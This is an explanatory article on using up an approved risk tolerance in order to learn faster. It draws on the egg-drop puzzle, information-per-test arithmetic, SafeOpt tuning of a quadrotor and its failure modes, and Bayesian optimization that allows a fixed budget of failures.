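# Using up an allowed risk in order to learn faster: evidence from learning algorithms, drug trials and software testing

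## What it means to use up a risk tolerance, and why the edge is informative

Using up a risk tolerance means deliberately acting close to the highest chance of failure that someone has approved in advance. The practice occurs wherever an activity may continue only while failures stay rare enough. A cancer trial raises the dose of a drug as long as severe side effects stay below an agreed rate. An internet company promises that its service will work for a stated share of each month. A learning algorithm that controls a machine tries new settings only if its model rates them safe enough. These limits are seldom zero, since a limit of zero would stop most of the activity, so they allow some failure. People can use that allowance to learn faster, because a trial at the limit can reveal where the limit really lies, while a trial far inside it usually gives the expected result.

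### Terms

In *Umeshisms*, Aaronson (2005) repeats a maxim from his doctoral adviser, the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani: "If you've never missed a flight, you're spending too much time in airports."

A frequent flyer might accept missing one flight in twenty. That figure is her *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk declared acceptable in advance. Her past trips suggest that she stays within it if she reaches the airport at least an hour before departure. Arrival times of an hour or more before departure make up her *certified region*, the set of behaviours approved as meeting the tolerance on present evidence. Arriving exactly an hour before puts her at the *edge* of that region, where the estimated risk is close to the tolerance. She might do this simply because she hates waiting. If she does it to learn how the queues affect her chances of catching the flight with that margin, she is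 *probing*, which means choosing a behaviour at the edge for the information it yields and not only for its immediate benefit.

A *violation* is an action that turns out to break the limit it was supposed to respect, which here means reaching the gate after it should have closed. *Realized harm* is the damage that actually follows, such as the cost of a new ticket and a night in a hotel. A violation can occur without harm, as when the plane is late and she boards after all. If she runs her 5 percent risk ten times and catches every plane, she has accepted the risk ten times and suffered no harm.

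Official definitions of a tolerance are looser. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on artificial intelligence, describes risk tolerance as readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives. A NIST glossary lists several definitions, including an acceptable level of variance in performance.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the user already knows to be safe, and an untested policy that is expected to perform better. The user sets a tolerance α, the highest acceptable average rate of violations. The procedure caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, then loosens the cap step by step. At each step it reweights the safe policy's past record to estimate how often the loosened policy would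 break the constraint, and adds a pessimistic allowance for the next, unseen action. It stops at the last setting before the estimate passes α. The guarantee holds on average, up to a small correction for how sensitive the calibration is to single data points. Prinster and colleagues point out that such an average is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but a poorer one for judging a particular action in a particular situation.

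### Two risks at the limit

At the edge, the traveller runs two risks that are easy to confuse. The first is the known risk she has accepted, a 5 percent chance of missing the plane. The second is that she may be wrong that an hour's margin gives her 5 percent. Her record may contain a run of lucky trips, or the airport may have changed its security checks, and the true chance may be 30 percent.

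Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the arithmetic for catastrophes, and it carries over to humbler limits. An expert who calculates the probability of an event X really supplies the probability of X on the condition that the argument behind the calculation, A, is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Their example is a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure had been 10 percent, adding one in a million would hardly change it.

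Many tolerances used in practice fall in between. Suppose a device is allowed to fail in 1 percent of its runs, but there is a 5 percent chance that its approval rests on a mistake and it actually fails in 30 percent. The chance of failure on the first run is then about 2.5 percent, and more than half of that comes from the possible mistake.

The difference grows with repetition. A hundred runs at a known 1 percent risk produce about one failure. If the approval was mistaken, the error affects all hundred runs, and the number of failures is nearer thirty unless somebody notices and stops. Keeping some distance from the edge helps, because a small error in locating the limit can turn an action at the edge into a violation but won't affect one well inside it. Some fields quantify the two risks separately. In cancer dose-finding, the maximum tolerated dose is the dose at which a chosen share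 of patients would suffer a severe side effect, and a "feasibility bound" caps the probability that the next patient's dose exceeds that maximum.

### The egg-drop problem

The simplest model of learning through failure is a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a 100-floor building from which an egg survives a fall. *Two eggs any style* (Parks and Wills, 2022) assumes that all the eggs are equally strong and that surviving a fall does not weaken an egg. It also assumes that an egg that breaks from one floor would break from any higher floor. There are 101 possible answers, since the egg might break even from the first floor.

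With n drops and B permitted breakages, the tester can tell apart at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,B)

thresholds, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i drops out of n. The argument is short. Any plan of testing ends in a record of passes and breaks, with no more than B breaks in it. (If the last permitted egg breaks early, fill up the rest of the record with passes.) Two thresholds that produce the same record look identical to the tester, so there cannot be more distinguishable thresholds than there are records, and the sum counts the records. Parks and Wills proved that a well-chosen plan reaches this maximum.

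If only one egg may break, the sum is n + 1, and the building takes 100 drops in the worst case, because the tester has to start at the first floor and climb one floor at a time. Allowing a second breakage reduces the worst case to 14 drops. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) states the rule for choosing floors with any number of eggs. With two eggs, the first drop is at floor 14, the next at 27, then 39, then 50, with each gap one floor shorter than the last. When the first egg breaks, the tester uses the second to try the floors in that gap one at a time, from the bottom up. Three breakages allow a worst case of 9 drops, four allow 8 and five allow 7. More eggs can't reduce it further, because one drop can at best halve the candidates and six halvings separate only 64.

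The second breakage saves 86 drops, the third saves five, and the fourth and fifth save one each. For a search of this size, there is a strong case for allowing a few failures but almost none for allowing many. Larger searches can benefit from more breakages. Papadopoulos proved that, as long as breakages are the limiting factor, the number of drops needed is within B of the B-th root of N × B!, where N is the number of floors and B is the number of breakages allowed. With two breakages, that is roughly the square root of 2N. A search of a billion floors takes 166 drops with five breakages and 30 with no limit, so a sixth or a tenth breakage would still be worth allowing.

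With zero breakages allowed, the sum is 1. The tester may drop an egg only from a floor already known to be safe, so every drop ends as expected and rules out no thresholds. Learning without failures requires a further assumption that relates untried floors to tried ones. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, get this assumption from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin at untried settings from measurements at tried ones.

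### What a tolerance buys per test

The egg puzzle limits the number of broken eggs and plans for the worst case. Testers often care about averages instead, and many tolerances are set as a probability per action. *Optimal Binary Variable-Length Codes with a Bounded Number of 1's per Codeword* (Bruno, De Prisco and Vaccaro, 2025) combines an average with a fixed limit. Its algorithm finds the plan with the fewest tests on average when some thresholds are likelier than others and at most D tests may give the more damaging answer. The paper gives the egg puzzle as a classic example of a problem where the possible answers are not equally harmful.

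One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely candidates. Suppose the result of a pass/fail test is uncertain only because the tester does not know where the threshold lies, and call the chance of failure a. On average the test yields

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits. Dividing by this figure gives the price of a bit, in tests and in failures.

| Chance of failure per test | Bits per test | Tests per bit | Failures per bit |
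|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 12.4 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Bolder testing needs fewer tests but causes more failures. Raising the chance that a test fails from 1 percent to 50 percent cuts the number of tests by a factor of twelve and multiplies the failures by four. The results for the building are close to those in the table. If all 101 thresholds are equally likely, climbing floor by floor takes about 51 drops on average and breaks one egg, while halving the remaining range each time takes about seven drops and breaks more than three.

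At a low tolerance, most of the expected information comes from the rare failures. When the chance of failure is 1 percent, a pass gives between 0.01 and 0.02 bits and a failure gives 6.6 bits, so failures account for about four fifths of what the tester can expect to learn. The edge is informative because failures are likely enough to matter there. Deep inside the certified region, the chance of failure and H(a) are both close to zero, so a long run of successes adds very little to what the tester already knew.

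The best failure chance per test depends on how bad a failure is compared with running extra tests. If a failure is as bad as ten extra tests, a tester learns most efficiently at a failure chance of about 16 percent per test. If it is as bad as a hundred extra tests, the best figure is about 3 percent, and for a thousand it is about half a percent. (*(α, β) Fibonacci Search* (2010) sets up an exact version of this problem, a search through a sorted list in which one answer carries a penalty of α and the other a penalty of β.) The same calculation gives a rough check on any stated tolerance. A limit of 1 percent per test is most efficient if a failure is as bad as around 450 extra tests. If failures are much worse than that, a tester who uses the whole tolerance is taking too much risk for the information gained, even though every test respects the limit.

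### Random outcomes and unequal failures

All of this assumes that a test at a given point comes out the same way every time. An egg may behave like that, but patients and computer networks do not. Where outcomes are partly random, the information in a test is the entropy of the average chance of failure minus the average of the entropies:

information = H(average chance of failure) − average of H(chance of failure),

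with the averages taken over the possibilities that the tester still considers open. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, use a formula of this form to work out how many tests such a search must take.

The subtraction can remove nearly all the information. If a tester thinks a setting's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent, the next run has a 1 percent chance of failure, as in the first row of the table, but it yields about 0.002 bits instead of 0.08. At that rate, one bit takes about 500 runs and five failures. If the tester knows that the risk is exactly 1 percent, the two terms cancel and the run yields nothing about the limit. Anything the tester can learn comes from doubt about where the limit lies, not from the known risk, and that doubt also makes the edge more dangerous than its stated figure.

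Randomness also makes it hard to learn near the threshold. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Doses far from the answer are easy to classify, but close to it, neighbouring doses produce almost indistinguishable outcomes. In such cases, they treat the exact answer as impossible to find and look for a point that is near enough.

Bold tests fail by more as well as more often. A first drop from floor 50 can overshoot the threshold by fifty floors, while a climber who goes up one floor at a time never overshoots by more than one. Leng and Kempe (2023), in *Binary Search with Distance-Dependent Costs*, studied searches in which the penalty for a wrong guess grows with its distance from the right answer, with medicine dosage among their examples. When guessing too high and guessing too low are penalized equally, halving the range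 never incurs more than four times the total penalty of the best possible plan. If overshooting carries a large penalty and undershooting almost none, going up step by step does much better than halving. In their model, the searcher learns the penalties only at the end, once the right answer is known, much as a drug's side effects can appear late.

Some failures end the learning altogether. As Prinster and colleagues observe, an agent that breaks a safety constraint in a high-stakes setting may have to go offline, and it then collects no data. Readers of Aaronson's post made a similar complaint about missing flights. One wrote that it can mean a night in the airport and a large bill, and another that it could mean no free seat for five days, which would cancel out the waiting time saved.

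### What the arithmetic leaves open

Whether it is sensible to use up a tolerance in order to learn therefore depends on who set the tolerance and for what purpose, which vary from case to case and appear in none of the formulas above. The traveller chose her own tolerance. NIST says the policies and norms of system owners, organizations, industries, communities and policy makers can influence a tolerance, and it expects tolerances to change over time. Someone who accepted a 1 percent failure rate because a useful service could not avoid it has not obviously agreed to experiments that push the rate up to 1 percent.

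It also matters who bears the harm and whether it can be undone. In the egg problem, the tester who learns from the broken eggs also pays for them. Elsewhere, one party can get the information while another suffers the failures. NIST notes that the risk remaining after all precautions directly affects users and communities. These people may have had no say in setting the tolerance. Calculating how bold to be also requires a value for each failure, measured in tests or money. A spoiled laboratory sample can be valued this way, but any value assigned to a death or a permanent injury is a contested moral judgement.

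Finally, the needed information may not lie at the edge. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes an algorithm that always picks the most informative safe test. It began on the boundary of its safe set and later also tested points inside it when those were expected to reveal more. Results from Prinster and colleagues also challenge the idea that failures yield enough information to justify them. They had a language model propose sequences for an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules, where a violation is a sequence that cannot work. Without any control, more than 80 percent of the proposals were soon violations. Runs with a limit on the violation rate, even a loose one of over 60 percent, ended with slightly better designs than the uncontrolled runs, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. In a separate experiment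 on choosing training data, a violation limit of 20 percent gave more accurate predictions than no limit on some of the datasets. The extra violations in the uncontrolled runs had used up trials that would have been more informative elsewhere.

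## A quadrotor that tunes itself without leaving its safe settings

SafeOpt is an algorithm that looks for the best settings of a machine while trying never to use an unsafe one. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published it in 2015, and engineers have since used versions of it to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. It does much of its testing at the edge of the range of settings it has certified as safe, so its record helps show whether a learner can get the information available there without causing failures.

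One of the first machines it tuned was a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. A drone's controller is a program that turns measurements of position and speed into commands, and its *gains* are the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to each measurement. Engineers usually tune gains by hand on the real machine. Bayesian optimization automates this by fitting a statistical model to the trials so far and using the model to choose the next one. The ordinary form tends to jump far from the settings already tried, because the model is most uncertain there, and these jumps can crash a real machine. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that methods designed without safety constraints often violate them in practice.

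### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The statistical model is a Gaussian process. Before any trial, it typically gives every setting the same expected performance and the same standard deviation, s. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the performance of any two settings, which shrinks as the settings get further apart. After one exact measurement, the standard deviation at any other setting falls to s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is its correlation with the measured setting. That is 44 percent of s at a correlation of 0.9 and 87 percent at 0.5. A trial therefore reveals much about nearby settings and very little about distant ones.

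SafeOpt also needs a limit h that performance must not fall below, at least one setting known to be safe, and a number L, the most that performance can change per unit of change in the setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the original algorithm, which repeats five steps:

1. Compute a lower bound ℓ(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the performance of every setting x, by going β standard deviations below and above the model's prediction.
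2. Certify a setting x′ if some already certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h. Even the steepest possible fall from x would then leave x′ above the limit.
3. Find the *expanders*, the certified settings whose measurement could enlarge the certified region. These satisfy u(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′.
4. Find the *maximizers*, the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best. Their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the region.
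5. Test whichever expander or maximizer has the widest gap between its bounds, and update the model.

Suppose a machine has a dial with settings 0 to 10, the limit is 0, and performance can change by at most 2 points per setting. After some trials at settings 2 and 3, the bounds might look like this:

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Expander? | Maximizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
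| 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 | yes | yes |

Setting 3 scores at least 4, so every setting within two of it must score at least 0, which certifies settings 1 to 5. Setting 3 is not an expander, because even a score of 5 there could not certify a setting three steps away. SafeOpt tests setting 5 next because it has the widest gap between its bounds. If the result narrows those bounds to 5 and 6, the lower bound of 5 certifies everything within two and a half settings, which adds settings 6 and 7 to the region. If the lower bound is only 0.5, the test certifies nothing new.

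The algorithm chose the outermost setting for two reasons. Only trials near the boundary of the certified region can show that settings beyond it are safe, and the model is usually most uncertain there because the boundary is furthest from past trials. The algorithm certifies a setting only if its worst plausible score is safe, so the truly safe region extends beyond the certified one, and early trials at the boundary usually have plenty of room. In the example, setting 5 may score anything from 0 to 8, and most of those scores would be comfortably safe.

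SafeOpt can learn from trials that don't fail because each one returns a score, whereas the egg-drop tester learns only whether the egg broke. The score shows by how much a setting passed. Because the slope limit caps how quickly the score can change between settings, a large enough margin guarantees that nearby untried settings are safe too.

SafeOpt's risk tolerance, δ, is the accepted probability that the true performance falls outside the bounds for at least one setting at some point in the run. As long as the bounds and the slope limit hold, every trial is safe. SafeOpt treats each setting as either safe or unsafe, so it fails only when its model puts the boundary between them in the wrong place, whereas the frequent flyer who accepts a 5 percent risk will miss some planes even if her estimate is perfect.

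### Thirty flights

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use of the method on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They dropped the slope limit L because they considered it one more number to tune. Their version certifies a setting as safe if the setting's own lower bound is above the safety limit. To check whether a setting is an expander, it calculates how many new settings would qualify if a trial of that setting came out at its upper bound.

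The drone had five seconds to move one metre, and its score penalized position errors and large commands. The algorithm tuned two gains, one for the position error and one for speed, on a grid of 10,000 combinations. The starting gains of −0.4 and −0.4 flew stably but badly. Lower gains made the drone unstable, and positive gains were certain to crash it. An unstable drone scores far worse than a stable one, so the score served as a proxy for stability. The safety limit was set slightly worse than the starting controller's score, because a limit equal to that score would have left no room to certify neighbouring gains as safe. (The surrounding text makes this intention clear, although the printed formula, taken literally, puts the starting controller just below the limit.)

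The kernel made the search cautious. Changing one gain by 0.05 reduced the assumed correlation to about 0.48, and changing it by 0.1 reduced it to about 0.14. The first three trials stayed close to the starting gains, later ones spread out to enlarge the certified region, and the last ones concentrated around the best settings. In 30 trials, no flight scored below the limit. The first controller had responded poorly, but the final one reached the target quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues showed this improvement in plots of the flights and did not give a percentage. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with both gains at 0.1, which makes the drone unstable.

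Thirty flights without a violation are encouraging but weak evidence about the risk. If the flights were alike and independent, they would rule out only violation rates above about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The bounds lay two standard deviations from the prediction, so even if the model was right, a setting whose lower bound sat exactly on the limit had a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of such settings would have produced at least one violation about half the time. The actual risk was probably lower, since the trials were spread over the whole certified region.

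### The price of the last few percent

As the certified region approaches the true limit, each further step takes more trials. Averaging n noisy measurements divides the standard error by the square root of n, so the number of measurements needed to show that a setting lies a distance g inside the limit is proportional to 1/g². Suppose the limit is a load of 100, one measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and the tester wants the load to be at least two standard errors below the limit. Certifying a setting that produces a load of 90 takes 4 measurements. A load of 95 takes 16, 98 takes 100, and 99 takes 400.

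Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, found the same inverse-square relationship in the number of samples that is enough for their algorithm to certify an option. The algorithm can sample unsafe options too, so it uses many samples because the measurements are noisy, not because it avoids risk.

A lower bound says how many trials even the best possible method must use. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, proved one for choosing the best of several drugs. In their simplest model, drug i has an unknown benefit θᵢ and an unknown toxicity μᵢ per unit of dose, and total toxicity must not exceed γ. The highest safe benefit is then γθᵢ/μᵢ. If Δᵢ is the amount by which drug i's highest safe benefit falls short of the best drug's, and measurement noise has a variance of 1, a method that names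 the wrong drug with probability at most δ needs on average at least

(2/3) × ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + θ*²/μ*² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²) / Δᵢ²

trials. The sum runs over the inferior drugs, and the asterisk marks the best one. The 1 is the ordinary cost of comparing two drugs, and the other two terms are the cost of finding out where their safety thresholds lie. If each drug's benefit per unit of dose is close to its toxicity per unit, both ratios are close to 1, and the safety terms roughly triple the number of trials.

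The squared distance in this lower bound is the difference in benefit between drugs, not the distance to the safety threshold. The distance to the threshold, also squared, appears in the number of trials that are enough for Wang and colleagues' own algorithm when a drug's highest available dose is safe. Their proof therefore does not show that every method needs that many trials to certify doses close to the threshold.

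A learner can often avoid certifying the last few percent of the range, which is worth doing only if the best setting may lie there. Camilleri and colleagues' algorithm discards an option as soon as it can show that the option is unsafe or inferior, whichever is easier. An option just inside the limit with a poor yield takes few trials to discard, because the algorithm doesn't need to establish whether it is safe. SafeOpt, by contrast, tests expanders whether or not they look promising. In simulated comparisons of up to 20 drugs, Wang and colleagues' algorithm needed about half as many evaluations as SafeOpt to identify the best one. They suspect that SafeOpt wasted trials finding the highest safe dose of drugs that were already clearly worse.

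Wang and colleagues also found that if benefit and toxicity rise with dose, but not necessarily in a straight line, tests at safe doses alone can't guarantee an upper limit on a drug's highest safe benefit. They therefore let the learner exceed the toxicity limit by a small amount, ε. One term in their sample count grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples that term.

### How the guarantee fails

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on β, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and each bound. The theory sets β to B plus a term for noise. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The resulting bounds are often too wide to be useful. The quadrotor flights set β to 2 instead. Every implementation known to Fiedler and colleagues replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3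 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. Versions that used a tolerance δ had it set to 1 percent. Final performance in the table is how far a run got from the limit toward the best possible value, as a share of the whole distance.

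| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (slope limit only) | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

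With the correct norm, a million runs produced no violations, so the algorithm used none of its 1 percent tolerance. The tradeoff was that nearly a third of the runs made no progress. When the norm limit was four times too low, the average violation rate stayed within the tolerance. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on one function more than 13 percent of runs produced a violation. This matters because an engineer has only one machine and cannot tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

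Finding a correct B is the harder problem. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that no known method derives an upper limit on the norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. Choosing a very high value doesn't solve the problem, as the runs with B = 20 show, and nobody can say how high would be high enough. Trial and error doesn't work either, because the trials used to find a suitable value would already need to be safe. The paper concludes that as long as safety depends on this norm, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice.

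The slope limit can fail in the same way. If performance in the dial example could actually change by 3 points per setting, a score of 4 at setting 3 would be compatible with a score of −2 at setting 5. SafeOpt would test setting 5 next, because it would appear both certified and highly informative.

### Repairs

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, is the remedy Fiedler and colleagues propose. It certifies settings using only a slope limit L and a maximum measurement error E. After measuring a score y at one setting, it certifies every setting at a distance d from it for which y − E − L × d ≥ h. If L and E are correct, no unsafe trial can occur, and β affects only how the algorithm explores. The safety rule no longer depends on the Gaussian process, so a badly chosen kernel can waste trials but cannot cause a violation.

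An engineer can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation, but can't get the norm that way. Still, the strong results in the table are partly due to information that nobody tuning an unknown machine would have. Fiedler and colleagues computed each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10 percent. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually explore everything within reach, although it explored well in their experiments.

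Noise is another weak point, because the usual theory assumes that extreme measurement errors are very rare. Radar and lidar errors can violate that assumption, and on real machines the size of the error often depends on the setting. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, draw random errors from a model of the noise and use the largest as a bound. For one trial of one measured quantity, 66 draws give 99.9 percent confidence that the real error exceeds the bound at most 10 percent of the time. The method works for any noise that a computer can simulate, but it still needs the norm of the unknown function.

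In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues also remove the norm. They generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far, and take the highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds. The functions may contain sudden jumps. They tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced upright, over 20 iterations. By the end, the pendulum swung much less, and no trial had exceeded its angle limits.

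The guarantee is weaker than that result. At the chosen level, it allows a violation probability of about 10 percent in each trial, or about two violations in 20 trials. It also assumes that the real machine behaves like a typical draw from the random functions, whose form the engineer chooses. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong choice to future work. Their method replaces a norm that nobody can calculate with a modelling assumption that is easier to understand, but a mistake in that assumption can still misplace the edge of the safe settings.

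### Safe settings out of reach

Even when its assumptions are correct, SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can reach from its starting point through settings it can certify as safe. If settings 6 and 7 on the dial were unsafe and 8 to 10 were excellent, it would never reach 8 to 10. A larger risk tolerance would not necessarily help, because measurements at setting 5 give little information about setting 9.

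Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, get around this by borrowing data. They simulated the tuning of mobile-phone antennas, where one real trial can take up to a day. Their algorithm finds the antenna whose past behaviour most resembles the new one's and, by default, copies ten of its data points into the new antenna's model before the search begins. In one run this produced three separate certified regions. However, they judge resemblance by a different parameter, assuming that two antennas that respond alike to changes in beam width also respond alike to changes in tilt. That held in the simulations, but where it does not, the certificates for distant regions may be wrong.

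Tuning also assumes that the machine can return to a safe setting after each trial, but a rover that skids into a ditch may be unable to get out. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies a location only if it is safe and the robot can get there and back to its starting area without leaving safe ground, even though its moves have partly random outcomes. The method assumes that the probabilities of those outcomes are known, and it still needs a limit on how sharply safety can change from place to place.

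These precautions make sense when a single violation could destroy the machine or injure a patient. When a crash would only spoil one experimental run, Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt a poor choice. They favour methods that accept a few crashes, because riskier exploration can find better final settings.

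## An optimizer allowed a fixed number of failures

An optimizer that may fail a few times can leave the region it has certified as safe and look for better settings elsewhere, which SafeOpt cannot do, but it needs a rule for when to risk a failure. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, give the example of an industrial drill. A few bad settings may break drill bits, but the owner may accept that to find a setting that drills faster. Their algorithm, failures-aware excursion search, gets T trials, of which at most B may fail. B is a *violation budget*, a fixed number of violations allowed over a whole run, like the permitted breakages in the egg-drop problem.

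### When to risk a failure

Like SafeOpt, the algorithm fits Gaussian processes to its past trials, and these give every untried setting a probability of being safe. Before each trial it also sets a required probability of safety, ρ, between 1 and 99 percent. If ρ is above 50 percent, the search is cautious and considers only settings whose probability of being safe is at least ρ. At 50 percent or below, the search is bold and has no cut-off. It multiplies a score for how promising each setting looks by the setting's probability of being safe, and tests the one with the highest product. A distant setting can then win if it looks promising enough, so the algorithm can jump over unsafe ground. It doesn't need a safe starting point either, since it searches boldly until it finds one. (One sentence in the paper links a large ρ with more tolerance for failure, but the formulas say the opposite.)

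After each trial the algorithm updates ρ. It works with z, the position of ρ on a normal curve in standard deviations, so that 1 percent is −2.33, 10 percent is −1.28, 50 percent is 0 and 99 percent is 2.33. With b failures and n trials left, the rule is

new z = z + F × (2.33 − z)/b − (z + 2.33) × b/(2n),

where F is 1 if the latest trial failed and 0 if it did not. A failure moves z toward the cautious end by 1/b of the remaining distance. That is a quarter of the way with four failures left and the whole way with one left. Every trial, failed or not, also moves z toward the bold end, and the pull is stronger when many failures remain for few trials.

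The table applies the rule to a run of 20 trials with five permitted failures, starting from Marco and colleagues' value of 10 percent.

| After trial | Result | Failures left | Trials left | Required probability of safety | Next search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5 | 20 | 10% | bold |
| 1 | safe | 5 | 19 | 8% | bold |
| 2 | safe | 5 | 18 | 6% | bold |
| 3 | failure | 4 | 17 | 25% | bold |
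| 4 | safe | 4 | 16 | 19% | bold |
| 5 | failure | 3 | 15 | 52% | cautious |
| 6 | safe | 3 | 14 | 42% | bold |

The first failure changes nothing in practice, because ρ stays below 50 percent. The second makes the search cautious for one trial, though a setting with a 48 percent chance of failing would still qualify. If trials 7 and 8 both failed, ρ would rise to 81 percent and then to almost 99 percent. The algorithm therefore takes most of its risks early, when it has many trials left in which to use what it learns.

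Once the allowed failures are used up, ρ stays at 99 percent for the rest of the run. A failure is then unlikely on any one trial, but fifty more trials at exactly 99 percent would include at least one failure in about 40 percent of runs, even if the model was right. If more allowed failures than trials remain, ρ drops to 1 percent, since there is no longer any reason to save them.

### What the experiments compared

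Marco and colleagues placed unsafe regions throughout two standard test functions, the six-dimensional Hartmann function and the ten-dimensional Michalewicz function, and allowed 100 trials and ten failures on each. They ran a third test on random three-dimensional functions, allowing 15 failures. They compared their optimizer with versions of two established methods, predictive entropy search and expected improvement, that handle constraints. Each cell gives the *regret*, which is how far the best safe result fell short of the best possible one, then the percentage of safe trials. Both are averages over 50 runs.

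| Test function | Failures-aware search | Predictive entropy search | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 6 dimensions | 0.09 (90%) | 0.14 (61%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Michalewicz, 10 dimensions | 0.70 (28%) | 0.74 (16%) | 0.75 (15%) |
| Random, 3 dimensions | 0.30 (52%) | 1.32 (14%) | 0.71 (21%) |

Failures-aware search had the lowest regret on all three. Its lead over predictive entropy search on the Hartmann function is small compared with the spread between runs and could be due to chance. On the Michalewicz function, no method came close to the best value.

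The competing methods did not factor in the failure budget, and Marco and colleagues stopped each run when the budget ran out. Stopping early lowers the percentages, which divide the number of safe trials by the number of trials allowed. On the Hartmann function, expected improvement made 68 safe trials on average and at most ten failed ones, so on average at least 22 of its 100 trials went unused. The 28 percent for failures-aware search on the Michalewicz function is odd because a run that used all 100 trials and had at most ten failures would have had at least 90 safe ones. Many of these runs must have stopped early or gone over the budget.

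Two further tests were closer to engineering. In the first, the algorithm tuned three settings of a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. It had to minimize errors while keeping the compressed network under 15 kilobytes, and was allowed 20 trials and five failures. Its best network took up 12.4 kilobytes and misread 0.76 percent of the digits. Its regret was again the lowest, though over only five repetitions. In the second test, it tuned the four gains of a controller that balances a pole on a simulated cart, with 100 trials and 15 failures allowed. A trial failed if the cart ran too far along its rail. Over ten repetitions, the algorithm found a better controller than either rival did.

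These results suggest that planning how to use a budget works better than ignoring it, but even that is uncertain because failures-aware search also scores settings in a new way. Some of its advantage in the constrained tests probably came from the new score rather than the budget rule. In a version of the Hartmann test without constraints, the score alone had a regret of 0.02, against 0.34 for the best of four established methods.

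The experiments do not show that the ten failures were worth allowing, because Marco and colleagues did not run a zero-failure method such as SafeOpt for comparison. They argue that such methods miss promising regions. The field also has no common test that would settle the question. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware and named the lack of standard control benchmarks as a significant gap.

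### Budgeting severity instead of counting

Counting failures gives slight overheating the same weight as a ruined compressor. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes violation-aware Bayesian optimization, which gives each violation a penalty that grows with its size and limits the total penalty. They tested it on a detailed simulation of a cooling system. The algorithm adjusted a valve and two fan speeds to reduce power use, while the refrigerant leaving the compressor was supposed to stay at or below 331 kelvin (58°C). The penalty was the square of the excess in degrees. A total penalty of 10 therefore allows ten trials at one degree above 331 kelvin, or one trial at just over three degrees above.

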